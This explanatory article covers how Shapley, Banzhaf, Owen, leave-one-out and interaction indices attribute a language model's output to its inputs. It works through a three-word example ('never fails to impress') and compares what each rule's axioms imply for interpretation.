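# Shapley, Banzhaf, Owen and interaction indices for attributing model behavior to interacting inputs

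## How is a model's output turned into a cooperative game?

Feature attribution techniques explain a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring each part of the input. For a language model, the parts may be words, sentences or whole documents, and each score represents how much that part contributed to the output. Many of these techniques take their arithmetic from cooperative game theory, which studies how groups split what they earn together. The parts of the input are treated as the members of the group, and the model's output as their earnings.

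The best-known rule for the split is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. The Banzhaf value comes from the analysis of voting power, and the Owen value adapts Shapley's rule to players who come in groups. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a guide to such rules for explaining AI systems, traces them to sharing out profits or costs and to judging whether a voting system is fair. Interaction indices score pairs and larger sets of players, which is useful when words act jointly, as in a double negative. All these rules start from the model's outputs for every possible selection of the input.

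Making that list takes several decisions. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) sorted 26 existing methods by how each one removes part of the input, which model behaviour it measures, and how it summarizes the measurements as scores. Gevaert and Saeys (2024) later proved, in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, that under mild conditions any removal-based attribution method amounts to a game-theoretic value or interaction index for some game, even if its inventors had no game in mind. The choice between Shapley and Banzhaf affects only how the measurements are summarized. The removal method and the measured behaviour define the game, so two analysts who choose them differently are dividing up different quantities.

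### Choosing the players

A player is an input unit that can be present or absent. A coalition is a set of players that are present while all the others are absent. With n players there are 2ⁿ coalitions, including the empty one and the full input. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for finding interactions in long prompts, uses the film review line "Her acting never fails to impress" as its running example. If each word is a player, this line has six players and 64 coalitions, and a 30-word prompt has more than a billion coalitions.

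The size of the unit therefore determines how much computation the scores require and what they mean. Many tools use the model's tokens, the words and word fragments into which software splits the text before the model processes it. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) argue that tokens can be too fine, and instead divide the text into paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words. Their system, MExGen, scores coarse units first, then splits a few sentences, selected by the user or an automatic criterion, and scores the pieces. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, because a new partition of the input creates a new game, as Naudot and colleagues point out for groups of features.

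MExGen lets an analyst exclude parts of the text from the set of players, such as punctuation, common function words, template strings like "Context:", or the question itself when only the supporting passage is of interest. Excluded text normally stays in the input for every coalition.

When a language model generates text, the choice of players can change which words get the credit. The model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes input for the next. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If the French words already generated count as players, most of the credit for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", which does help predict the next word. If only the prompt's words are players, the credit goes mainly to "black".

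Nguyen measured the effect on 120 short factual questions with an open model, OLMoE-1B-7B. The model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution, and the question received 25%. Holding those earlier tokens fixed also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens, replacing about half of the top five. The scores came from Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. This method does not use coalitions, but it involves the same decision about which inputs are eligible. Neither attribution is wrong, but it is a mistake to conclude from a large share on the model's own words that the prompt did not matter. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy.

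### Giving each coalition a number

The value function v assigns each coalition S a number v(S), which is in principle the model's output when only the players in S are available. A language model has no built-in way to make players unavailable, so the analyst must choose a baseline for the absent ones, such as a mask token, a sampled replacement, or nothing at all. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley-based work. Notation varies from paper to paper. For example, Kang and colleagues first use S for the masked words, which reverses the sets in the formulas.

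The output has to be a single number because the rules add and subtract outputs. For a classifier, an obvious choice is the logit of the positive class, which Kang and colleagues use. This logit is the model's raw score for "positive" before it converts its scores into probabilities.

Free text needs more work. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the word "scalarizer" for any function that maps an output text to a number. When the model's probabilities are available, their scalarizer is the average log-probability of the original answer:

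v(S) = (1/ℓ) · [log p(y₁ | x(S)) + log p(y₂ | y₁, x(S)) + … + log p(y_ℓ | y₁ … y_ℓ₋₁, x(S))]

Here y₁ to y_ℓ are the ℓ tokens of the answer the model gave to the full prompt, and x(S) is the prompt with only the players in S present. The answer stays fixed, and for each coalition the analyst runs the model on the reduced prompt and records how probable that answer is. Suppose an answer has two tokens, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5 under the full prompt, and 0.4 and 0.5 when a certain sentence is missing. Removing the sentence then lowers v by 0.347, from −0.458 to −0.805. Kang and colleagues use the same quantity for generated text and call it negative log-perplexity.

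Some commercial models return text without probabilities. For these models, Monteiro Paes and colleagues have the model answer the reduced prompt, then measure how similar the new answer is to the original one. One measure is the cosine similarity between the two answers' embeddings, which are vectors that represent the texts. Another uses a second model to estimate whether one answer entails the other. In their tests on summarization and question answering, some of these text-only measures produced explanations close to those from log-probabilities, though this depended on the model and the task.

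Such agreement does not make the two procedures equivalent. Nguyen treats re-scoring the original answer and generating a fresh one as different explanatory settings, which seems right. Re-scoring measures how well the remaining prompt supports the exact words the model wrote, whereas a fresh answer may completely paraphrase those words and still count as close.

Attributions also depend on the scale used to measure the output, even for the same token. Nguyen ranked prompt tokens by their contribution to the answer token's logit, log-probability, and probability. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.57 between the logit and log-probability rankings, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability. The last two rankings can differ even though a probability and its logarithm always rise and fall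 together, because attribution depends on the sizes of changes, and taking a logarithm alters those.

Game theorists require v(∅) = 0, since an empty coalition earns nothing. A model given a fully masked prompt still produces an output, so the analyst subtracts the value of that output from every v(S). This does not change the differences between coalitions.

### A game with three words

The phrase "never fails to impress", from Kang and colleagues, is short enough to work through in full. The players are "never" (N), "fails" (F) and "impress" (I), and v is a score for positive sentiment. The numbers are invented for illustration.

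| Words present | v |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| never | −1 |
| fails | −2 |
| impress | 2 |
| never, fails | −1 |
| never, impress | −1 |
| fails, impress | −2 |
| never, fails, impress | 3 |

"Impress" alone gets a positive score. Adding either of the other words makes the score negative, and adding both makes it higher than for "impress" alone. Kang and colleagues report similar behavior in the real sentence, where masking "never" changes the model's score from positive to negative.

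### What one word adds

The marginal contribution of a player i to a coalition S that lacks it is the change in v when i joins:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

"Never" has four marginal contributions in this game, one for each coalition of the other two words. It adds −1 to the empty coalition, +1 to "fails", −3 to "impress", and +5 to "fails" and "impress" together. A single score for "never" has to summarize these four numbers, two of which are negative and two positive.

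The cheapest way is to keep one and drop the rest. Leave-one-out keeps the marginal contribution to the largest coalition. With P for the set of all players, it is

v(P) − v(P without i)

Leave-one-out needs only n + 1 runs of the model, one for the full input and one for each removal. Monteiro Paes and colleagues include it as a baseline, and newer work still uses it. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores a prompt token by dividing the probability of the response given the whole prompt by its probability given the prompt without that token, then taking the logarithm. This is leave-one-out with the log-probability of the response as v. The paper also notes that a language model does not directly output the second probability, which is the problem of absent words again.

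In the three-word game, leave-one-out gives "never" 3 − (−2) = 5, "fails" 3 − (−1) = 4 and "impress" 3 − (−1) = 4. The scores sum to 13, although the whole phrase is worth only 3. They are also all positive, so "fails" appears to be a positive word. Kang and colleagues criticize the same outcome on the real sentence, where methods that score words individually attribute positive sentiment to "never" and "fails". The 4 correctly measures the effect of deleting "fails" from the complete phrase, but leave-one-out doesn't show that adding "fails" to "impress" alone lowers the score by 4.

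### What two words add together

To measure whether two players act jointly, one can check whether the contribution of one depends on the presence of the other. The discrete derivative for a pair i and j, at a coalition S that contains neither, is

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

This equals the marginal contribution of i when j is present minus the marginal contribution of i when j is absent. Swapping i and j doesn't change the result. *Faith-Shap* (2022) treats it as the marginal interaction of the pair in the presence of S, which is positive when the two reinforce each other, negative when they interfere with each other, and zero when their effects are additive.

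For "never" and "fails" the derivative is −1 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 2 when "impress" is absent, and 3 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 8 when it is present. The two words reinforce each other either way, but much more strongly when "impress" gives them something to negate. For "never" and "impress" the derivative is −1 + 1 − 2 + 0 = −2 without "fails" and 3 + 1 + 2 − 2 = 4 with it. These two words work against each other in "never impress" and together in the full phrase, so describing their interaction as simply positive or negative would omit its dependence on "fails".

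Similarly, the derivative for three players is a pair's derivative with the third player present minus its derivative with that player absent. Starting from "never" and "fails" gives 8 − 2 = 6, and starting from "never" and "impress" gives 4 − (−2) = 6. Any starting pair gives the same result, so the 6 belongs to the three words as a set.

### Splitting the game into dividends

Derivatives depend on the surrounding coalition, so there are many of them. Dividends remove that dependence. The dividend of a set S is what remains of v(S) after subtracting the dividends of all smaller sets inside S. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) puts it in plain terms as the part of v that the members create jointly and no proper subset creates. In closed form,

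d(S) = the sum of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T) over every subset T of S

where |S| is the number of players in S. The signs alternate because subtracting the pairs removes the single players too often, and the formula has to add them back. The idea has several names. *shapiq* (2024), a benchmark and software library for Shapley interactions, uses "Möbius interactions" and identifies them with what game theorists call Harsanyi dividends. A dividend is also a discrete derivative, as Gevaert and Saeys show: it is the derivative for S taken at the empty coalition.

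For the three words the calculation runs as follows.

| Set | Calculation | Dividend |
|---|---|---|
| N | −1 − 0 | −1 |
| F | −2 − 0 | −2 |
| I | 2 − 0 | 2 |
| N, F | −1 − (−1) − (−2) | 2 |
| N, I | −1 − (−1) − 2 | −2 |
| F, I | −2 − (−2) − 2 | −2 |
| N, F, I | 3 − (−1 − 2 + 2 + 2 − 2 − 2) | 6 |

Adding up the right dividends returns any entry of the original game. "Fails" and "impress" together give −2 + 2 − 2 = −2, and the full phrase gives −1 − 2 + 2 + 2 − 2 − 2 + 6 = 3. This works for every game:

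v(S) = the sum of d(T) over every subset T of S

The dividend of S is defined as v(S) minus the dividends of all proper subsets of S, so the dividends of S and its subsets sum to v(S). Only these numbers have this property, because each single player's dividend must equal that player's value, which then determines the dividends of pairs, and so on for larger sets. Gevaert and Saeys express the same fact with unanimity games, in which a coalition scores 1 if it contains every member of some fixed set and 0 otherwise. Any game with n players is a weighted sum of 2ⁿ − 1 unanimity games, seven for the three-word game, and the weights are the dividends.

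Dividends also explain why the leave-one-out scores total 13. Taking "never" out of the full phrase removes every dividend that involves "never", and these sum to −1 + 2 − 2 + 6 = 5. The 6 is the dividend of all three words, so taking out "fails" or "impress" removes it too. The total therefore counts each single-word dividend once, each pair's dividend twice and the three-word dividend three times, which gives −1 − 4 + 18 = 13.

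If instead all joint dividends, those of pairs and larger sets, were zero, every marginal contribution of a player would equal that player's own dividend. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* concludes that every weighted average of marginal contributions would then give the same answer. The Shapley and Banzhaf values are both such averages, so they can differ only because of joint dividends. In the three-word game, the joint dividends are 2, −2, −2 and 6, which are larger on the whole than the dividends of the single words.

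Whether two inputs have a nonzero joint dividend can depend on the scale of v. Suppose a model gives an answer probability 0.1 when two sentences are both missing from the prompt, 0.2 when only one is present, and 0.4 when both are. In probability, the pair has a dividend of 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.1, so the sentences reinforce each other. In log-probability, each sentence adds log 2 whether or not the other is present, so the dividend is zero. Anyone who reports an interaction between parts of a prompt should therefore also report the scale.

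### The four axioms

Dividends describe the game completely, but there is one for every non-empty coalition. A rule that gives each player a single score has to assign the joint dividends to individual players, and the classical way to choose such a rule is to list conditions, or axioms, that it should meet. According to *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007), Shapley was looking for a fair and unique way to distribute a surplus among the players. The four conditions below use φᵢ(v) for the score of player i in a game with v(∅) = 0.

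- Efficiency: the scores add up to the value of the full input. φ₁(v) + … + φₙ(v) = v(P)
- Symmetry: two players who add the same to every coalition get the same score. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S without i and j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v)
- Dummy: a player who adds one fixed amount to every coalition gets that amount. If v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = v({i}) for every S without i, then φᵢ(v) = v({i})
- Linearity: in a weighted sum of two games, each player's score is the same weighted sum of that player's scores in the two. φᵢ(a·v + b·w) = a·φᵢ(v) + b·φᵢ(w)

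If v(∅) is not set to 0 by convention, efficiency requires the players' values to sum to v(P) − v(∅). Serrano's dummy axiom says only that players who add nothing should get nothing, a weaker condition that Gevaert and Saeys call the null axiom. Instead of linearity, Shapley used additivity, which covers sums of games, not weighted sums. He proved that exactly one rule satisfies all four conditions.

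The conditions make most sense when the players are people with an interest in the result. Gevaert and Saeys illustrate this with a rule that pays each player the average worth of the coalitions to which that player belongs. In their example, three players are worth 8 together, but the rule pays them 4.25, 5 and 6, nearly twice the amount available. The player who gets 4.25 adds exactly 1 to every coalition, yet would be paid more for the same work if a colleague became more productive, and the colleague could fairly object. Efficiency prevents the total from exceeding what is available, and the dummy axiom prevents this player from gaining through a colleague's work. Serrano finds the least ethical content in additivity and regards it as a mathematical convenience that keeps the solution simple to compute.

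In the three-word game, no word adds a fixed amount to every coalition and no two words are interchangeable, so only efficiency directly constrains the three scores, which must sum to 3. Linearity lets the other conditions apply, because a rule can then treat each of the seven dividends as a separate small game. In the small game for "never" and "fails", those two words are interchangeable and "impress" is a dummy.

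## Which axioms correspond to something an interpreter needs?

Shapley's axioms describe a fair way to share a surplus. Someone who explains a model's output has no surplus to share and wants the scores for other purposes. Sarpong and Commey argue that choosing an attribution method means choosing which axioms to keep, and impossibility theorems show that no method can keep everything one might want. It therefore helps to start from what an interpreter might need the scores to do:

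- give zero to inputs that the model did not use
- reveal when inputs act jointly
- predict how the output changes when the analyst removes inputs
- stay stable when software splits the same text into different tokens
- account for the whole output

The dummy axiom covers unused inputs, and efficiency covers the whole output. No classical axiom covers joint effects, removals or changes of tokens.

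We can check the rules against these needs by computing scores for the three-word game. Three players can join in six orders. A given player joins first in two, last in two, and second in two, once after each of the others. The Shapley value averages the player's contribution over these orders, so it gives a weight of 1/3 to what the player adds to the empty coalition, 1/3 to what it adds to the other two together, and 1/6 to what it adds to each of them alone. The Banzhaf value gives all four contributions a weight of 1/4. The word "never" adds −1 to the empty coalition, +1 and −3 to the other two words individually, and +5 to both together, so its Shapley value is −1/3 + 1/6 − 3/6 + 5/3 = 1, and its Banzhaf value is 2/4 = 0.5.

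| Rule | never | fails | impress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Shapley | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Banzhaf | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

### Unused inputs

If adding a word never changes v, whatever other words are present, all of these rules give that word zero. But "unused" has another meaning in the literature. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza et al., 2023) looks for minimal sets of features that guarantee the model's decision however the remaining features change. A feature in none of these sets is irrelevant in this sense. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can have non-zero Shapley values and that relevant features can have Shapley values of zero.

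A simplified version of a loan example from Biradar and colleagues shows how this happens. A rule approves anyone with a high credit score or a large bank balance, and an applicant has the score but not the balance. The score alone guarantees approval, so the low balance is irrelevant. Let v(S) be the chance of approval given only the facts in S, with each missing fact equally likely to be favorable or unfavorable. Then v is 3/4 for no facts, 1 for the score, 1/2 for the low balance, and 1 for both. The low balance changes v by −1/4 when added first and by 0 when added after the score, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is −1/8.

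This doesn't violate the dummy axiom, because the low balance does change v. If v(S) is instead 1 when the facts in S guarantee approval and 0 otherwise, the low balance never changes v, so its Shapley value is zero. Naudot and colleagues likewise attribute such failures to the value function, not to Shapley's rule. The example supports their view, but it also means that a non-zero score is evidence that the model uses an input only in the sense of "use" that v defines.

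Biradar and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring features directly from the minimal sets. One of their rules, the Deegan-Packel index, splits one point equally among the features in each set. In their full example, the applicant qualifies through the credit score, through the balance, or through age and purpose together. The credit score and the balance get 1 each, and age and purpose get 1/2 each.

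The dummy axiom also works in only one direction. It gives an unused input a score of zero, but a model may rely heavily on an input that scores zero. In the three-word game, "fails" has a Shapley value of 0 even though its marginal contributions are −2, 0, −4 and +4.

### Joint effects

Suppose a model can answer a question only when three documents are all in the prompt, so that v is 1 for the full input and 0 for every other coalition. In a different prompt, each of three documents states the answer, so v is 1 whenever at least one is present. An interpreter would want to know which case applies, because deleting one document prevents the model from answering only in the first case.

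| Game | Shapley, each player | Banzhaf, each player | Leave-one-out, each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three needed | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Any one suffices | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0 |

In the all-needed game, a player adds 1 when it joins the other two and adds nothing otherwise. In the any-suffices game, it adds 1 only when it joins the empty coalition. The Shapley value weights both of these coalitions by 1/3 and the Banzhaf value weights both by 1/4, so each value gives a player the same score in both games. Any other symmetric and efficient rule also gives the same scores in both games, because three interchangeable players who must share 1 get 1/3 each.

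The dividends do differ. In the all-needed game, the only non-zero dividend is 1, for all three players together. In the any-suffices game, each player has a dividend of 1, each pair has −1, and the three together have 1. The negative dividends for pairs indicate redundancy, and a single score per player cannot represent them.

Leave-one-out separates the two games, but its zeros in the any-suffices game make it look as if none of the documents mattered. Similar redundancy can occur when a language model writes out its reasoning step by step. The same number may appear several times, and the model may settle a later token by something like a vote among the copies. Blanking one copy then hardly changes the token's log-probability, even though the token depends heavily on the number. If any one of three copies is enough, leave-one-out gives each about 0, while the Shapley value gives each 1/3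 of the effect. If two copies are needed, the Shapley and leave-one-out scores stay the same and the Banzhaf values rise to 1/2 each. An interpreter can therefore tell from the 1/3 that the number mattered, but not how many copies one would have to remove to change the result.

### Predicting removals

An additive attribution makes predictions that one can check. Adding the scores of the players in S to some starting value b gives a predicted value for S, written v̂(S). Faithfulness measures how close these predictions come to the model's real outputs. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, a cheaper successor to SPEX, define it as

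R² = 1 − [sum of (v̂(S) − v(S))²] / [sum of (v(S) − v̄)²]

Both sums run over all coalitions, and v̄ is the average of v over them. The result is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse.

The same formula works for any selection of coalitions, with v̄ as the average of their values. The next table gives R² in the three-word game, first for all eight coalitions and then for only the full phrase and the three versions with one word missing.

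| Rule | Starting value b | R², all eight | R², at most one word missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −10 | −7.34 | 1 |
| Shapley | 0 | −0.87 | −1.44 |
| Banzhaf | −1 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

Leave-one-out subtracts the value without a word from the value of the full phrase, so b scores 3 − 13 = −10. These scores predict every single-word deletion exactly but are very inaccurate for everything else. The Banzhaf scores give the best additive fit when all coalitions count equally, but that fit reaches only 0.23 because joint dividends make up so much of this game.

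The coalitions the analyst samples thus determine which explanation looks faithful. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves a general "no free lunch" theorem of this kind. If a simple explanation cannot match the model everywhere, then however accurate it is on one set of altered inputs, it does badly on another. The same point applies to attribution rules such as the Shapley and Banzhaf values. Both are semivalues, which are averages of marginal contributions that meet the dummy axiom and whose weights depend only on coalition size. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses an earlier theorem that every semivalue is the best additive fit under its own weighting of coalitions, apart from a constant added to every player's score. Choosing a semivalue therefore means choosing which coalitions the scores should predict well.

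The Shapley value comes from an additive fit that gives most weight to very small and very large coalitions. With ten players, a coalition of one or nine counts 70 times as heavily as a coalition of five. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) explains that the fit must also match the values of the empty and full inputs exactly. This requirement is another form of efficiency, and it can make the fit much less accurate. In the three-word game, it fixes the intercept b at 0, which gives an R² of −0.87. With b at −1.75, the same Shapley scores would give an R² of 0.17.

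Kang and colleagues test each explanation on 10,000 random masks, and Butler and colleagues on 1,000. Butler and colleagues report that SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley values, can have an R² below 0 on such tests. The three-word game shows that a negative R² can come largely from the starting value, so it is weak evidence that the scores are in the wrong proportions. Random masks also vary little in how many words they keep. A uniformly random mask of a 400-word review almost always keeps between 170 and 230, so a high R² on these masks is little evidence that the scores predict the effect of deleting a single sentence.

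### Success and counterfactuality

Naudot and colleagues supplement the classical axioms with principles that deal more directly with explanation. Success requires that at least one player gets a non-zero score in every game where v is not zero everywhere. Counterfactuality requires a player's score to be positive if removing that player from the full input lowers v, negative if it raises v, and zero if v stays the same. A stricter version, quantitative counterfactuality, requires the score to equal v for the full input minus v with that player removed. Only leave-one-out can meet the strict version, since the principle is its definition, and Naudot and colleagues call the proof mostly a sanity check.

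Some of the principles hold only in certain classes of games. A game is monotone if adding players never lowers v, and strictly monotone if adding players always raises it.

| Principle | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf | Owen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | no | yes | no | yes |
| Symmetry | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Zero for players who add nothing | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Success | strictly monotone games | monotone games | monotone games | monotone games |
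| Counterfactuality | yes | strictly monotone games | strictly monotone games | strictly monotone games |
| Quantitative counterfactuality | yes | no | no | no |

Leave-one-out fails efficiency, since its scores total 13 in the three-word game. It also needs the stricter condition for success, because all three of its scores are zero in the any-suffices game even though that game is monotone. Naudot and colleagues give a game in which all three Shapley values are zero even though every player affects the output. In this game, v is 1 for player 1 alone, 1 for players 2 and 3 together, and 0 for every other coalition. Player 1 adds 1 to the empty coalition, 0 to player 2, 0 to player 3, and −1 to players 2 and 3 together, so its Shapley value is 1/3 + 0 + 0 − 1/3 = 0. Player 2 adds 0 to the empty coalition, −1 to player 1, 1 to player 3, and 0 to players 1 and 3 together, so its value is −1/6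 + 1/6 = 0. Player 3's value is also zero, by symmetry with player 2. All three Banzhaf values are zero as well.

Efficiency limits this failure. The Shapley values must sum to v(P), so they can all be zero only if the full input has the same value as the empty one. Biradar and colleagues also list this protection as a merit of efficiency. The Banzhaf value lacks it. Suppose a prompt contains three negating words, and v is 1 when an odd number of them is present and 0 otherwise. Adding a word to each of the four subsets of the other two changes v by +1, −1, −1 and +1, so every Banzhaf value is zero even though the full input is worth 1. The Shapley values are 1/3 each.

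In monotone games no contribution is negative, so contributions cannot cancel. Games on text are rarely guaranteed to be monotone. The three-word game is not, and counterfactuality does not hold in it. Deleting "fails" from the full phrase lowers v by 4, but the word's Shapley value is 0 and its Banzhaf value is −0.5. Anyone who used the Banzhaf value to guide edits would expect the deletion to raise v.

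### Different tokens

Symmetry requires interchangeable players to get equal shares, but it doesn't define what counts as one player. Suppose a model returns 1 only when "not" and "dreadful" are both present. Each word has a Shapley value of 1/2. If a tokenizer splits "dreadful" into two tokens, and the model returns 1 only when all three tokens are present, each token gets 1/3. The combined share of "dreadful" rises to 2/3, even though the text hasn't changed.

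Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) show in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that adding an exact copy of one feature to a model can change the Shapley values of all the features. For example, if an output needs A and B, each gets 1/2. If C is a copy of B and the output needs A and either B or C, A gets 2/3, and B and C get 1/6 each. Kumar and colleagues point out that when a sensitive feature has a perfectly correlated stand-in, two audits of effectively the same model can give different results, depending on whether they count the stand-in as a player.

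Efficiency keeps the total fixed through such changes, but not the individual shares. The closest axiom is 2-efficiency, which the Banzhaf value satisfies. Covert and colleagues describe it as rough immunity to the merging of players.

### Is a fair share an explanation?

Efficiency makes a set of scores a division of the output. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) reserves the term "feature attribution" for scores that satisfy it. In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) consider efficiency the critical axiom for explanation because it ties the scores to the quantity under study. They think Shapley's other axioms offer little justification outside game theory.

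Efficiency also gives the scores a unit. *Feature Importance* (2023) asks what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. If v is a logit, it means that the feature is credited with 7.2 of the logit difference between the full input and the empty one. This is only a partial answer, because there may be no single change to the prompt that moves the logit by 7.2.

The efficiency axiom alone allows many different attributions. If the three words join in the order "never", "fails", "impress", their contributions are −1, 0 and 4. In the reverse order, "impress" contributes 2, "fails" −4 and "never" 5. Both lists sum to 3, so an efficient rule could give "never" −1 or 5. Any average over orders is also efficient, whatever probabilities the analyst assigns to them. Il Idrissi and colleagues welcome this freedom and suggest choosing the rule to suit the study. In one of their examples, a model does not use a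 feature that is correlated with one it does use. The Shapley value still assigns the unused feature part of the output's variance, whereas proportional marginal effects, another efficient rule, assigns it none.

An interpreter who only wants a ranking doesn't need the efficiency axiom, because multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the order unchanged (Kwon and Zou, 2022, *WeightedSHAP*). The Shapley value is the only efficient semivalue (*Seeing Through Distractions*, 2026), so dropping the axiom allows other weightings. Kwon and Zou learn the weights from data, and on several real datasets their top-ranked features recovered the model's predictions better than Shapley's did.

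Kumar and colleagues make the more basic objection that a division can be fair to the players and still explain little. They consider a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. If v is the expected output given the known features, it is zero until every feature is known. This is the all-needed game again, so every feature gets an equal share, whatever its value. With two features whose values are 10 and 0.1, each gets half of the product.

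Kumar and colleagues also draw on research into how people explain things. People usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, and they prefer some contrasts to others. In one example, a beetle grows long wings at a certain temperature if it has either of two mutations, and this beetle has both. People cite the temperature, because it was necessary and neither mutation was. Shapley's rule divides the credit among all three, giving 2/3 to the temperature and 1/6 to each mutation. The objection is weaker than it seems, because this split still ranks the temperature first. But leave-one-out gives 1 to the temperature and 0 to each mutation, which matches the preferred explanation exactly.

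Linearity has also drawn criticism. Li and colleagues judge a ranking by adding players one at a time from the top down and summing the outputs after each addition. They found two four-player games in which the Shapley ranking achieves the highest possible sum, but when they add the games together, the Shapley ranking achieves the lowest. Adding Shapley values across outputs, as linearity permits, can therefore produce the worst possible ranking by this measure.

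Naudot and colleagues reply that a rule explains well only if the game matches the question. This resolves the example of the irrelevant bank balance but not that of the beetle, where the game is right and the interpreter wants to know which causes were necessary. Fairness alone is therefore a poor reason to choose the Shapley value. A better reason is that the reader will treat the scores as shares. Someone who reports that a document supplied 40% of the change in an answer's log-probability needs the percentages to add up. But efficiency does not provide an accurate prediction of a deletion's effect, which is what someone deciding which document to delete needs.

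## When do Shapley and Banzhaf values disagree, and which should be preferred?

The Shapley and Banzhaf values both average a player's marginal contributions, so they can disagree only because they weight those contributions differently. For n players the formulas are

Shapley: φᵢ = the sum of [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] over every S without i

Banzhaf: βᵢ = the sum of [1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] over every S without i

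The fraction in the Shapley formula is the probability that, when the players join in random order, exactly the players in S come before i. Every coalition size receives the same total weight, 1/n. The fraction in the Banzhaf formula is the probability of getting S by tossing a coin for each of the other players. Medium-sized coalitions receive most of the weight because there are more of them. Naudot and colleagues compare the weights for eight players, where a player can join a coalition of zero to seven others:

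| Others already present | Coalitions of that size | Shapley weight of each | Banzhaf weight of each | Shapley total for the size | Banzhaf total for the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 7 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/128 | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| 1 or 6 | 7 | 1/56 | 1/128 | 12.5% | 5.5% |
| 2 or 5 | 21 | 1/168 | 1/128 | 12.5% | 16.4% |
| 3 or 4 | 35 | 1/280 | 1/128 | 12.5% | 27.3% |

The gap widens as the input gets longer. In a 400-word review, coalitions that keep at least 90% of the other words get a tenth of the weight in a word's Shapley value. They have almost no effect on its Banzhaf value, which depends almost entirely on versions of the review with about half the words missing.

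### How each value shares out a dividend

Dividends make the difference easier to see. When a player joins a coalition, it brings in the dividend of a set only if all the other members of that set are already there. Suppose the set has t members. In a random order, the player is the last of the t to arrive with probability 1/t. With coin tosses, the other t − 1 members are all present with probability 1/2^(t−1). The two values are therefore

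φᵢ = the sum of d(T) / t over every set T that contains i

βᵢ = the sum of d(T) / 2^(t−1) over every set T that contains i

where t is the size of T. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, give the Banzhaf formula in this form, and both follow from the more general formulas in *Faith-Shap*.

| Size of the set | Shapley share per member | Banzhaf share per member | Part of the dividend that Banzhaf pays out |
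|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 100% |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 75% |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 50% |
| 5 | 1/5 | 1/16 | 31% |
| 10 | 1/10 | 1/512 | 2% |

Shapley and Banzhaf values split the dividends of single players and pairs in the same way, so they can differ only through dividends of three or more players. If a model's output contains only single-word and pairwise effects, the two values are identical, and the Banzhaf values also add up to the full output.

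The three-word game has one dividend of that size, the 6 for the whole phrase.

| Word | Own dividend | Half of its pairs' dividends | Share of the 6, Shapley | Shapley value | Share of the 6, Banzhaf | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | −1 | 1 − 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| fails | −2 | 1 − 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| impress | 2 | −1 − 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The Shapley values sum to 3 and the Banzhaf values to 1.5, because the Banzhaf value leaves out a quarter of the three-word dividend. Each word's Banzhaf value is 0.5 lower than its Shapley value, so the ranking is the same. The rankings match in any three-player game, because only the dividend of the full set can make the two values differ, and it changes every player's value by the same amount.

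With four players, the Shapley and Banzhaf values can rank the players differently. Suppose three documents raise the log-probability of an answer by 1, but only when all three are in the prompt, and a fourth document adds 0.3 regardless of the others. The Shapley value gives 0.33 to each of the three and 0.3 to the fourth, so the fourth ranks last. The Banzhaf value gives 0.25 to each of the three and 0.3 to the fourth, so the fourth ranks first. Neither ranking is wrong, because the fourth document adds more in a typical half-empty prompt, while each of the other three adds more when the prompt is complete.

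The dividends also explain why "fails" has a Shapley value of zero although its removal lowers the output by 4. Removing the word takes away all of its dividends, −2 + 2 − 2 + 6 = 4. The Shapley value counts only a third of the 6, and the resulting 2 cancels the word's own −2. The zero is a coincidence of these numbers. If the three-word dividend were 7 instead of 6, the two rules would give "fails" opposite signs, with a Shapley value of 0.33 and a Banzhaf value of −0.25, and its removal would lower the output by 5. An interpreter should be careful about calling a word "positive" or "negative" when it has large joint dividends.

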